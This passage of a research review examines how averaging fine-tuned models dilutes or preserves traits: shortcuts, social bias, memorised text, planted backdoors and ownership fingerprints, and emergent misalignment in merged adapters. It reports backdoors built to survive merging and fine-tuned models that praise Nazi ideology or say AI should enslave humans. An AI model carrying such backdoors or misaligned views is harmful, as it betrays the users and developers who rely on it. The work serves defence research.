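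In another pair, the two models seem to share a trait on a broad test but have learned different rules. Any example that fits the token-in-context rule also fits the single-token rule, so a model that learned only the single-token rule passes the token-in-context test despite having learned nothing about the context token. Between the two models, one rule gave way to the other quite suddenly, and the two rules almost never worked at once. The test didn't show most of this change because either rule is enough to pass it. Accuracy did drop around the switch, which breaks the inequality, since both parents had near-perfect scores.

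Finally, Zaman and colleagues averaged six models, each with its own shortcut. The averaged model used all six shortcuts at about chance level, and it classified sentiment significantly more accurately than the individual models (p < 0.05). A single model trained on the combined data lost only a few of the shortcuts. That makes sense, because each shortcut still works on its own examples in the combined data, and a network with enough capacity can learn them all.

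The six-model result probably overstates the effect of dilution alone, because some of the rules contradict each other. If a review contains token 0 and then token 1, the ordered-pair rule makes it negative and the last-token rule makes it positive. OR and AND also disagree whenever the two tokens differ. Any six of the seven rules include at least one of these contradictory pairs, so some of the deltas were pulling in opposite directions. The clinic's four good downloads would only lack the dosing advice, not pull against it. Dilution must still account for part of the effect, since the ordered-pair and token-in-context rules don't contradict each other and both vanished at the midpoint.

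Zaman and colleagues deliberately made the shortcuts independent, so the experiment gives little evidence about traits that depend on one another or on a useful skill. In 2026 Zhou and Rodolà found the same difference between shared and unshared behaviour in much larger, misaligned language models.

### Which weights carry a shortcut

Zaman and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves the task and removes the shortcuts because different networks use the same weights for knowledge they share and different weights for knowledge they don't. To test this, they computed the Fisher information of every weight on 200 movie reviews, here the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives the label. To isolate a shortcut, they reversed each review's label and inserted tokens that matched the new label, so that only the shortcut led to the right answer.

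They then scaled each network's Fisher values to sum to 1 and measured the overlap between two networks. With one value per weight, their measure simplifies to

overlap = Σⱼ √(F₁ⱼ F₂ⱼ)

where F₁ⱼ and F₂ⱼ are the two networks' values for weight j. It is 1 if the values match exactly and 0 if the networks use entirely separate weights. For the ordered-pair and token-in-context models, the overlap was 0.81 on the ordinary task and 0.69 on the shortcuts. For single token and token in context, it was 0.77 and 0.68.

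The differences are in the expected direction, but they are modest and come from only two pairs of models. An overlap of 0.68 is far from separate sets of weights. One of the second pair's rules contains the other, so that pair should also have had the greater overlap on shortcuts, but it didn't. The inputs may explain part of these differences, because both networks saw identical text in the ordinary test, while the shortcut tests put different tokens into each network's copy.

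### Age and gender bias in tweets

The second experiment used PAN16, a set of real tweets whose authors' age and gender are known. Zaman and colleagues planted a gender bias in one classifier's training data by sampling tweets so that men had written 80% of those with a positive label and 20% of those with a negative one, while keeping age balanced. For an age-biased classifier, they did the same with young and old authors.

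They measured bias in two ways. Demographic parity, for a label y and groups g and h, is

DP = Σ_y |P(model gives y | g) − P(model gives y | h)|

With two labels, the sum counts the same difference twice, so a DP of 0.185 means the classifier gives the positive label to one group about 9 percentage points more often than to the other. The true-positive-rate gap compares how often the model correctly recognises each label in the two groups, taking the root mean square of the differences over labels. Zero is best on both measures.

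| Model | Age DP | Age TPR gap | Accuracy (%) | Gender DP | Gender TPR gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.185 | 0.088 | 87.7 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 87.2 |
| INLP | 0.076 | 0.041 | 79.7 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 87.1 |
| LEACE | 0.206 | 0.100 | 87.4 | 0.118 | 0.080 | 87.4 |
| Trained on both sets | 0.099 | 0.045 | 89.4 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 89.4 |
| Merged | 0.063 | 0.028 | 87.1 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 86.7 |

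INLP and LEACE edit a model's internal representations so that a linear classifier can't predict the author's group from them. The merged models were less biased than models edited with either method, but about half a point less accurate than the biased models.

The paper's headline reduction of up to 68% is the fall in the age TPR gap from 0.088 to 0.028. The other three reductions are 66%, 61% and 47%. The age and gender scores in the merged row come from different models, with the age-biased model given a mixing weight of 0.3 for the age scores and 0.4 for the gender scores. Zaman and colleagues chose these weights by looking at the bias scores, so someone merging models without knowing the age or gender of the people who wrote the tweets should expect smaller reductions. They also don't report scores for a classifier trained on balanced tweets, so there is no baseline for calculating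 how much bias the merged models retain.

The paper acknowledges that merging also brings in the partner model's bias. Training one model on both datasets produced a more accurate model than merging did, with less gender bias. Unlike the shortcut rules, the skews weaken when the data are pooled. If the two datasets are equally large, men write about 65% of the positive tweets instead of 80%.

### Social bias that the base model already has

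In the tweet experiment each bias had a partner without it. Real language models mostly get their stereotypes from pre-training, so all the models in a merge tend to share them. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, call it a flawed premise to assume that an unbiased partner exists. They make a substitute. First they train the base model further on stereotyped sentences, which gives a bias delta δ_b. Then they subtract that delta from the base to get a "bias-inverted" model, and merge this with the base. Before a rescaling step, giving the inverted model a mixing weight α yields

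(1 − α)θ₀ + α(θ₀ − δ_b) = θ₀ − αδ_b

This method has the form of an average, but it works by subtracting a bias that the researchers have identified and amplified. Ordinary averaging can be done without knowing what the bias is.

The experiments applied seven merging rules to 13 GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights, using α from 0.1 to 0.5. Plain averaging reduced bias modestly on all three bias tests and mostly preserved ability. The mean score on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, fell from 0.854 to 0.823 at α = 0.5. TIES lowered it to 0.214 and sometimes overcorrected the bias, producing anti-stereotyped answers. Bias had no consistent relation to model size, and LLaMA-2-7B hardly changed under any rule.

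The comparison is a little unfair to some of the rules. Changing α apparently had no effect on TIES or the Karcher mean, which averages weights along a curved surface. Each scored exactly the same at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 on every ability test. Shirafuji and colleagues left the merging software's other settings at their defaults, which may have caused part of the damage.

Another approach trains one model per demographic group and combines them. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaMA-2-7B on hate-speech detection, where a common worry is that a classifier treats posts about different groups differently. The merged model was fairer for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups than a single model fine-tuned on everyone's data.

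The merge used task arithmetic, and the gender result depends on the scale applied to the deltas. With seven groups, plain averaging corresponds to a scale of about 0.14. Raising the scale from 0 to 0.2 brought accuracy to a peak but widened the differences between groups. The differences shrank only at scales of about 0.3 and above, and the reported model used 0.8. The improvement in fairness therefore came from adding deltas at nearly full strength, and is little evidence that diluting them helps.

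The effect also depends on which group's delta is added. Adding only the delta for men to the jointly trained model steadily narrowed the average gaps, while adding only the one for Native Americans widened them and left accuracy about the same. More generally, *FairMerging* describes how merging can widen the gaps between groups even when average accuracy stays competitive. It attributes the gap to how far the merged weights move from the target model and how unevenly that move affects the groups' losses.

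Merging can still improve accuracy for every group at once. In *InterCorrect* (2026), plain averaging of speech-recognition models trained for different demographic groups gave a word error rate of 6.31% on the age breakdown, compared with 7.07% for the base model, and 6.63% on the gender breakdown, compared with 7.65%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups could stay the same despite these improvements.

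### Memorised news articles

For their third experiment, Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on a different set of 3,000 news articles. Every set included the same 1,000 articles. After ten passes through the data, the models had memorised much of it.

They measured memorisation by comparing a model's loss on an article with the base model's loss on the same article:

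ratio = average of exp(model's loss − base model's loss)

The base model has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio means more memorisation. The table also shows perplexity on new articles, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Ratio, articles only one model saw | Ratio, articles all saw | Perplexity, new articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
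| One fine-tuned model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3–35.8 |
| Average of two | 0.48 | 0.23 | 31.6 |
| Average of three | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.2 |
| One model on three sets combined | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

The merged model lost much of what only one of the original models had memorised, but almost nothing of what they had all memorised. For shared articles, merging was worse than training one model on all the data, with a ratio of 0.24 for the merged model and 0.32 for the single model. If a patient's phone number is in every team's data, averaging the teams' models protects it less than training one model on the pooled data would.

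Using a ratio of 1 as the baseline also makes the merged models seem to retain less memorised text than they do. The fine-tuned models predict unfamiliar news worse than the base model does, with perplexity about 1.5 times the base's. For the average of three models, the ratio on new articles is about 1.3. Its ratio on the articles that one parent had memorised is half that, so those articles still stand out clearly.

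If the score on new articles is treated as zero memorisation, and scores are compared as logarithms because losses add, the averages of two, three and four models keep roughly 53%, 36% and 27% of the memorisation. The model that memorised the text makes up 50%, 33% and 25% of these averages, so memorisation falls almost in proportion to that model's share, without the sudden drop seen for shortcuts. Based on these results, removing 95% of the memorisation would require averaging about twenty models.

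Zaman and colleagues ran into the same problem with an earlier measure based on membership inference, which counted how many training texts an attacker could identify as such. This test couldn't properly distinguish the merged models from their parents, because the merged models still remembered their training texts better than new ones. They designed the ratio to detect the remaining difference. The ratio is evidence of weaker memorisation, but not that an attacker would fail.

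The pattern held for 5, 15 and 20 passes through the data. The effect on general ability was less consistent. Merged GPT-2 models predicted new articles better than any of their parents, a beneficial exception to the inequality, but the base model was usually better still. In a repeat with BERT, the average of four models was worse than every parent, with a perplexity of 6.68 compared with 5.98.

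These numbers also come from updating every weight of a small model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models memorise far less when fine-tuned with LoRA, so averaging may have less memorised text to remove from today's adapters. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) studied federated learning, in which several parties train on private data and a server repeatedly combines their updates. LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning, though it helped Mistral 7B less than Llama 2 7B. Duplicated text was much more likely to be memorised, which fits the result for shared articles. The experiment did not compare averaging with no averaging.

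Researchers who need a privacy guarantee look to methods other than averaging. *FlexOlmo* (2025) joins separately trained expert networks into one model without averaging them. Its tests could extract little training data, but the paper still recommends that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) adapts differentially private training so that the resulting models merge better. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) combines models' outputs instead of their weights. However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) showed that earlier methods of this kind can be highly vulnerable to extraction attacks.

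## Backdoors and ownership marks: hidden behaviour that sometimes survives

A backdoor works much like Zaman and colleagues' single-token shortcut, except that whoever planted it keeps the trigger secret, so someone merging the model can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Averaging requires only a few other models, whereas many defences require the training data or some knowledge of the attack.

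### Five backdoors in one merge

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose averaging to clean backdoored models. Their main tests used BERT, a small model, and SST-2, a set of movie reviews, as did Zaman and colleagues' first experiment. Arora, He and colleagues trained five models on data that was one-fifth poisoned. Each model had a different kind of trigger, but the planted answer was always "negative".

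- BadNet inserts a few rare strings, such as "cf" or "tq".
- InsertSent inserts a whole sentence, "I watched this movie".
- Syntactic rewrites the review in an unusual sentence structure.
- LWS replaces words with chosen synonyms.
- BITE works in many ordinary words that the poisoned data ties to the planted label.

They then averaged the models in different combinations. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the percentage of triggered reviews that a model wrongly labels negative.

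| Backdoor | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Mean | 95.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

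Averaging all six models lowered mean attack success from 95.0% to 23.1%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. A clean model scores 18.4% on the same attack test, because some triggers change the review so much that any classifier would struggle with it. Most of the remaining 23.1% is therefore not due to the backdoor. If the clean model's score is taken as the baseline, the six-model average retained about 6% of the attack's effect. The LWS and BITE attacks retained the most, at about 14% and 15%.

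Merging the five backdoored models removed their backdoors almost as well with no clean model present. Each model is clean with respect to the other four triggers, so the model carrying any given backdoor made up only one fifth of the merge. Arora and colleagues describe this merge as more effective than adding a single clean model. The difference in shares is probably the whole explanation, since a backdoored model merged with one clean model makes up half of the result.

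The backdoors didn't survive even though all five models had the same planted answer. A backdoor survives only if the models share a response to the same trigger, as they would if five teams had fine-tuned on the same poisoned dataset.

The result held beyond BERT. With RoBERTa-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, averaging six models cut BadNet's attack success rate on SST-2 to between 5% and 8%. It also held when less of the training data was poisoned, down to 1%. Averaging was less effective on some other tasks. On a dataset of offensive tweets, mean attack success fell from 96.8% to 50.5%, compared with 42.4% for a clean model. On QNLI, a task about whether a passage answers a question, it fell from 98.9% to 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for a clean model.

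For instruction-tuned language models, merging with a single clean model was enough to remove most of the backdoor behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested a backdoored model from a public contest on detecting hidden triggers. It produced the planted text on 98.5% of triggered inputs before merging and 2% after. The rate for another backdoor, which made a model judge texts too favourably, fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model.

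### When clean partners fail to clean

Someone with a suspect model can't count on finding a clean one trained on the same data, so Arora and colleagues trained clean models on three other review datasets (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and averaged them with the backdoored SST-2 models.

| Clean partners | Carrier's share | BadNet success (%) | InsertSent success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
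| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8 | 72.9 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 23.9 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 30.5 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| All three | 1/4 | 13.1 | 5.1 |

The IMDB model alone had almost no effect, while all three models together did nearly as well as five partners trained on SST-2. This resembles the threshold example, where a carrier still fires when its share is a half but stops when its share is a third.

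But the share alone can't explain the results, because it is one half in each of the first three rows, where InsertSent success runs from 24% to 99%. A real clean classifier pushes the score towards the correct answer, whereas the clean model in the threshold example adds nothing to it. When a positive review contains the trigger, the carrier pushes towards "negative" and the clean partner pushes towards "positive". The partner pushes harder the more accurately and confidently it classifies that kind of review. The IMDB model may have pushed less hard on SST-2's short snippets than the other two did.

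A backdoor also seems to survive merging better when the backdoored model has been trained longer than the clean one. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for 3, 6 or 9 passes through the data and merged them in pairs. The worst pair combined a backdoored model trained for 9 passes with a clean one trained for 3, and attack success stayed at 67.3%. The carrier in the threshold example also survives more dilution when it has been trained harder. Merging more models offset this effect. In 200 random merges of six models with mixed training lengths, attack success was always far below that of the backdoored models alone, and often close to the clean model's.

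They also used eight sentiment classifiers that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, with little information about their training. They merged a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of these classifiers, and attack success again fell substantially. This is probably the most realistic of their tests, although all eight classifiers did the same task as the backdoored model.

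### A merge that kept 83% of attacks

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, found a case where merging a backdoored language model with a clean one left the backdoor largely intact. They merged pairs of models and used a dataset of short texts labelled with six emotions.

In one pair, a model trained only on clean texts was merged with a model trained only on backdoor examples. The merged model classified 92% of ordinary texts correctly and gave the planted answer on 83% of triggered ones. In another pair, the backdoored model was trained on the full clean dataset plus a smaller number of backdoor examples, and the other model on a tenth of the clean data. Merging them cut the rate of planted answers on triggered texts from 72% to 8%, and accuracy on ordinary texts was again 92%.

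Chen and colleagues explain the 83% by noting that merging is usually meant to combine the skills of specialist models. When one model has learned only the clean task and the other only the backdoor, the merged model does both. In the pair that merging cleaned, both models did the emotion task and one also had a backdoor. That backdoor was weaker before merging, which may account for part of the difference.

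In the third pair, merging again removed the behaviour that only one model had, but this time it was the ability to classify ordinary texts. That model was trained mostly on backdoor examples, with a few clean ones, and classified 93% of ordinary texts correctly. The other was trained only on backdoor examples. After merging, attack success was 100% and accuracy on ordinary texts was 0%. Each result comes from a single pair of models on one dataset, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

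The pattern suggests a defence. Chen and colleagues make their own clean partner for merging by training a LoRA adapter on the task with about a tenth of the usual clean data. Merging with this partner lowered the success of a backdoor attack whose trigger words are scattered across the prompt. On the emotion task, attack success fell from 98.9–100% to 8–13% in GPT-J, LLaMA and Llama 2. The full method also adds text to the prompt that contradicts the planted answer. This text helped little by itself, leaving attack success at 97% in Llama 2.

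### A backdoor as a vector

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate what these merges are diluting. They fine-tune one copy of a model on clean data and another on poisoned data for the same task, then subtract:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The carrier's delta is then a clean delta plus the backdoor vector, and one can add any amount of the vector to a clean model. In experiments with CLIP image classifiers, adding more of the vector hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images but sharply increased attack success. Someone merging models therefore can't use that accuracy to judge how much of the vector is left.

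Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones trained on the same task. The backdoor was an ordinary one, triggered by a fixed patch covering 1% of the image, and a tenth of the vector was far too little to keep it working. The attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on one dataset and 0.26% on another, and accuracy was the same as for ten clean models.

Other backdoors survived the same merge much better. One designed to survive merging still worked on 27% of triggered images in the first dataset and 84% in the second, at the same one-tenth share. Pawlak and colleagues tried to remove it by subtraction, much as Shirafuji and colleagues did with social bias. The defender trains their own backdoor with a simple trigger, computes its vector, and subtracts that from the merged model. This can work only to the extent that different backdoors' vectors point in similar directions,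 and it helped only partly. Depending on the defender's trigger, attack success fell from 27% to 21% or 17% on the first dataset, and from 84% to 67% or 65% on the second. Against the most durable backdoor in the paper, subtraction lowered attack success on the second dataset from 99.99% to 99.83% at best.

These are all image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether the account carries over to language models.

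### Merging specialists keeps their backdoors

Arora and colleagues merged the backdoored model only with models that did the same task. People often merge models because they do different tasks, and in that case the evidence is much less favourable. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different kind of image. The two that classified satellite and aerial photographs had backdoors, while the other four, which classified handwritten digits, cars, house numbers and textures, were clean.

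With the merging method that gave the best accuracy, attack success stayed above 70% on the two backdoored tasks and averaged over 35% across all six. For some of the clean tasks, images with the trigger also fooled the merged model more often than they had fooled the task's own clean model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some weights, so a backdoor in those weights affects all the tasks.

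Different tasks make such a difference because only one of the six models can classify satellite photographs, so that skill is itself an unshared trait. A method that keeps it must keep most of what that model alone learned, including the backdoor. The other five models don't counteract the backdoor either, since they have never learned the right answers for satellite photographs. Multi-task methods also tend to add a larger share of each model's delta. Task arithmetic, as Yang and colleagues applied it, adds each delta at 0.3 of its size, nearly double the one sixth that plain averaging would give.

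The same reasoning applies to Chen and colleagues' 83% result, where the backdoor was one model's entire task. It is also consistent with Pawlak and colleagues' view that attacks are harder when all the merged models do the same task.

### Filtering weights during the merge

If averaging can't be relied on to dilute a backdoor, one can try to find the part of the weights that encodes it and leave that part out. This is hard to do without knowing the trigger or which model has the backdoor.

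For each task, Yang and colleagues' method computes a small disturbance of the images that changes the merged model's answers, and uses it as a stand-in for the backdoor's trigger. This assumes that a backdoored model reacts to both in much the same way. One filter then finds the weights most sensitive to the disturbance and resets them to the base model's values. A second filter, optimised in turn with the first, protects accuracy by reducing conflicts between tasks. Compared with other merging methods, this lowered accuracy by about 1% and attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points, which still leaves a working backdoor where the attack had succeeded more than 70% of the time.

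*DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) reports a better result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A backdoored diffusion model produces one particular picture when the starting noise contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues merged pairs of models with equal weights, in 14 combinations of attack and dataset. One or both models in each pair had a backdoor.

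Plain averaging reduced the attack success rate to zero in 10 of the 14 cases and to 0.2% in an eleventh. The other three cases all used a backdoor made to survive merging, and their attack success rates were between 48% and 100%. In one of those three, the averaged model was also so bad at generating ordinary images that a user would notice. Its FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, was 429, compared with 46 to 49 for the other attacks on that dataset.

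The attack success rates of zero are slightly less reassuring than they look, because an attack counts as successful only if the image comes out almost exactly as the attacker planned. A weakened backdoor could fail this test and still distort the image.

The defence removes one block of one source model at a time and measures how the output changes, on normal inputs and on inputs disturbed with noise, patches, overlays or textures. It repeats this with the sources mixed in different proportions. A block is suspicious if disturbance greatly increases its effect and the effect keeps the same direction as the proportions change. The defence then shrinks the suspicious parts of the delta towards the base model, as far as it can without raising the loss on clean images by more than 2%. It doesn't increase the other source's share to compensate, because that source might also have a backdoor.

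After this filtering, Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in any case. They tested 3,072 triggered generations for each condition on the smaller images, so the true success rate there is probably below 0.13%. On the larger images, which were celebrity portraits, they tested 768, so the bound is about 0.5%. However, image quality was uneven, with FID scores of 186 and 340 in two of the portrait cases. They had also tuned the method on two cases that used the merge-resistant backdoor, including at least one of the three hard cases.

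### Ownership marks as a second test

A company that releases a model's weights may train the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, and want this behaviour to survive so that the company can recognise copies later. This is called a fingerprint, and is technically a backdoor with a harmless output. Studies of fingerprints measure retention at many mixing weights, which studies of backdoors seldom do.

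Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, marked Llama 2 7B Chat with a fingerprint and a quantisation watermark, and merged it with WizardMath, a model fine-tuned from the same base to solve mathematics problems. The quantisation watermark makes the model print a fixed message at full numerical precision but behave normally when its weights are compressed to fewer bits.

A merge counts as good here if it keeps at least 70% of the chat model's rate of refusing harmful requests and 70% of WizardMath's accuracy. In every good merge, the fingerprint appeared in 100% of tests, while the watermark never appeared in more than about a quarter. The watermark depends on keeping each weight within a narrow range where compression rounds it to the same value, and averaging moves the weights out of that range.

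The claim about fingerprints is based on few merges. With the chat model's weight between 0.1 and 0.8, only 4 of the 32 fingerprint merges met the quality standard, and all four used some form of TIES. No plain average met it, though one missed by less than one question out of fifty.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints into one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the marked model with the Instruct version and, separately, with the unmarked base. Their measurement is finer than that of Cong and colleagues, who checked their fingerprint with eight prompts and so could only measure in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

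| Marked model's mixing weight | Cong and colleagues, averaging (%) | Cong and colleagues, TIES (%) | Nasery and colleagues, averaging with Instruct (%) | Nasery and colleagues, averaging with base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 87.5 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 92.1 | 94.1 |

Averaging with the base only shrinks the delta, so the last column directly measures how behaviour fades with dilution. With half the delta, 74% of the fingerprints survived, and with a fifth, 12% did. Retention was above the mixing weight at high weights and below it at low weights, as expected if each fingerprint has its own threshold and some are much stronger than others. At a weight of one half, averaging with the Instruct model instead of the base lowered retention by another 13 points, presumably because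 that model's training favours other replies.

How much of a mark survives depends strongly on the merge rule. At a merge weight of 0.2, averaging removed Cong and colleagues' fingerprint completely, while TIES kept 87.5% of it. TIES drops small entries, and if it drops the other model's entry for a parameter, the marked model's entry isn't averaged with anything and can go into the merged model undiluted. Adding DARE to TIES even brought back the watermark. At a merge weight of 0.5, the merged model printed the watermark's message in 98.5% of tests but was almost useless for anything else.

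The choice of merging rule mattered less for backdoors when the models were similar. In Arora and colleagues' six-model merges on SST-2, averaging, Fisher merging and TIES left mean attack success at 23.1%, 23.5% and 22.8%. When the merge included models fine-tuned on other datasets, TIES removed backdoors less effectively than averaging. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule makes little difference to their defence, but one backdoor in a LLaMA chat model kept 36.5% attack success under TIES and 10.5% under a weighted average. Someone merging models to try to remove unwanted behaviour would do better with averaging.

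Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) found in *MERGEPRINT* that ordinary fingerprints almost vanish once the marked model's weight is one half or less, under every merge rule they tried. This conflicts with Cong and colleagues' results, although both groups tested the same fingerprinting method on the same two models. One difference is that Yamabe and colleagues, in their main test, put the mark in WizardMath and merged it with the chat model. How firmly each group trained its fingerprint may also matter.

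Yamabe and colleagues then designed fingerprints to survive merging. They merged three models, two of which had fingerprints. With equal weights, both fingerprints appeared every time. When one fingerprinted model's weight was 0.1, its fingerprint still appeared in at least 93% of tests. Most of their fingerprints survived merges of up to seven models.

People can deliberately build traits that survive merging or appear only after it, as Blanchard and colleagues' theorem about a contributor who chooses the update suggests. The five backdoors in Arora and colleagues' main experiment came from attacks designed without merging in mind, so the fall from 95% to 23% is evidence about accidental poisoning and unprepared attackers. For a prepared attacker, the closer comparison is the 84% that survived among nine clean models.

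## Broad misalignment and narrow harm in merged adapters

Fine-tuning can produce harmful behaviour that the training data never showed, unlike the shortcuts and backdoors in the earlier experiments, which were trained in directly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help, each answered with insecure code and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

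Training on secure code didn't cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This led Betley and colleagues to suspect that the intent implied by the answers affects what the model learns. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusal training, because the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests.

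Other researchers then got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. An adapter trained on one of these datasets shows both the narrow harm and the broad misalignment, and Zhou and Rodolà measured how merging affects each.

### Merging two misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà used public adapters for two chat models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one on risky financial advice. To measure broad misalignment, they asked eight general questions about subjects such as boredom, gender roles and ruling the world. A judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and coherent answers counted as misaligned if their alignment score fell below a cutoff.

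The judge seems reasonably reliable. It agreed well with a judge from a different developer on 621 answers (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). It also agreed with one human annotator on 90% of 62 answers.

When they merged the medical adapter with the financial one, both adapters were broadly misaligned, but each narrow habit was present in only one of them. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of the weighted mean of the two parents' rates. For comparison, it also shows the results of merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task.

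| Partner's mixing weight | Qwen, misaligned partner (%) | Qwen, benign partner (%) | Llama, misaligned partner (%) | Llama, benign partner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 51 | 86 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

When both adapters were misaligned, the merged model kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight. At equal weights it kept 95% on Qwen and 92% on Llama, compared with 1% on each when the partner was benign. Zaman and colleagues had seen the same difference between shared and unshared shortcuts, but their two models had learned the shared shortcut from the same rule, whereas these adapters had learned broad misalignment from unrelated data.

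This result can hold even if the two adapters changed different weights. Suppose one delta raises the model's internal score for a misaligned answer by s₁, and the other raises it by s₂. As long as the outputs respond roughly linearly to the weights, an equal average raises the score by (s₁ + s₂)/2, wherever in the network the two changes are. So averaging can preserve the bad behaviour even when the two deltas look unrelated in a weight-by-weight comparison.

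All of these experiments merged LoRA adapters. Zhou and Rodolà did not test merges of fully fine-tuned models, where training also changes parts that an adapter leaves unchanged, such as the embeddings and the output layer.

### Broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

Broad misalignment fell surprisingly fast as the benign partner's mixing weight increased. When the partner's weight was 0.4 and the carrier's was still 0.6, only 10% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 5% of Llama's remained.

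Emergently misaligned models usually give misaligned answers less than half the time. They are on the lower part of the logistic curve, where a small fall in the score removes a large fraction of the bad answers. In the earlier logistic example, by contrast, the carrier showed its behaviour 98% of the time, and half of the delta kept most of it.

Zhou and Rodolà measured narrow harm with versions of the same eight questions adapted to the adapter's field. For the financial adapters, one of these was "I'm a financial advisor. How do I make a quick buck?" Narrow harm also faded, but more slowly than broad misalignment. On Qwen's medical adapter, with the benign partner at 0.4, the merged model kept 37% of the narrow harm and 10% of the broad misalignment.

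They compared the two traits in four adapters at seven mixing weights. In 22 of the 28 comparisons, the merged model kept significantly more of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment, and no comparison showed a significant difference in the other direction. Most of the other six came at the lightest dilution, where neither trait had faded much, or at the heaviest, where both were nearly gone. Merging with two other benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieval, gave the same pattern on Llama, again with 22 of 28 comparisons significant and none reversed. When they changed the judge's cutoffs, 19 to 22 of the first 28 comparisons were significant.

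The size of the gap depends on the adapter. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted each adapter with random weights at a mixing weight of 0.25, Qwen's medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm. Qwen's financial adapter kept 87% and 88%, so there was almost no gap. The medical results are better evidence because the medical questions came with the public adapters, whereas Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves.

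### How a merged model can look safer than it is

Suppose the clinic's fifth download gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, and the clinic merges it with a benign adapter at a mixing weight of 0.4. If both rates fall as they did on Qwen, the merged model gives misaligned answers to about 3% of general questions and 22% of medical ones. A test of eight general questions, asked once each, then has a 78% chance of finding no misaligned answers, compared with 6% for the original download.

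Broad misalignment, such as praising dictators, is easier to notice than narrow harm. Merging removes it first and leaves much of the harm in the field where the clinic uses the model. A tester therefore has to ask questions from the field the suspect adapter was trained on, which is difficult if nobody knows which field that was.

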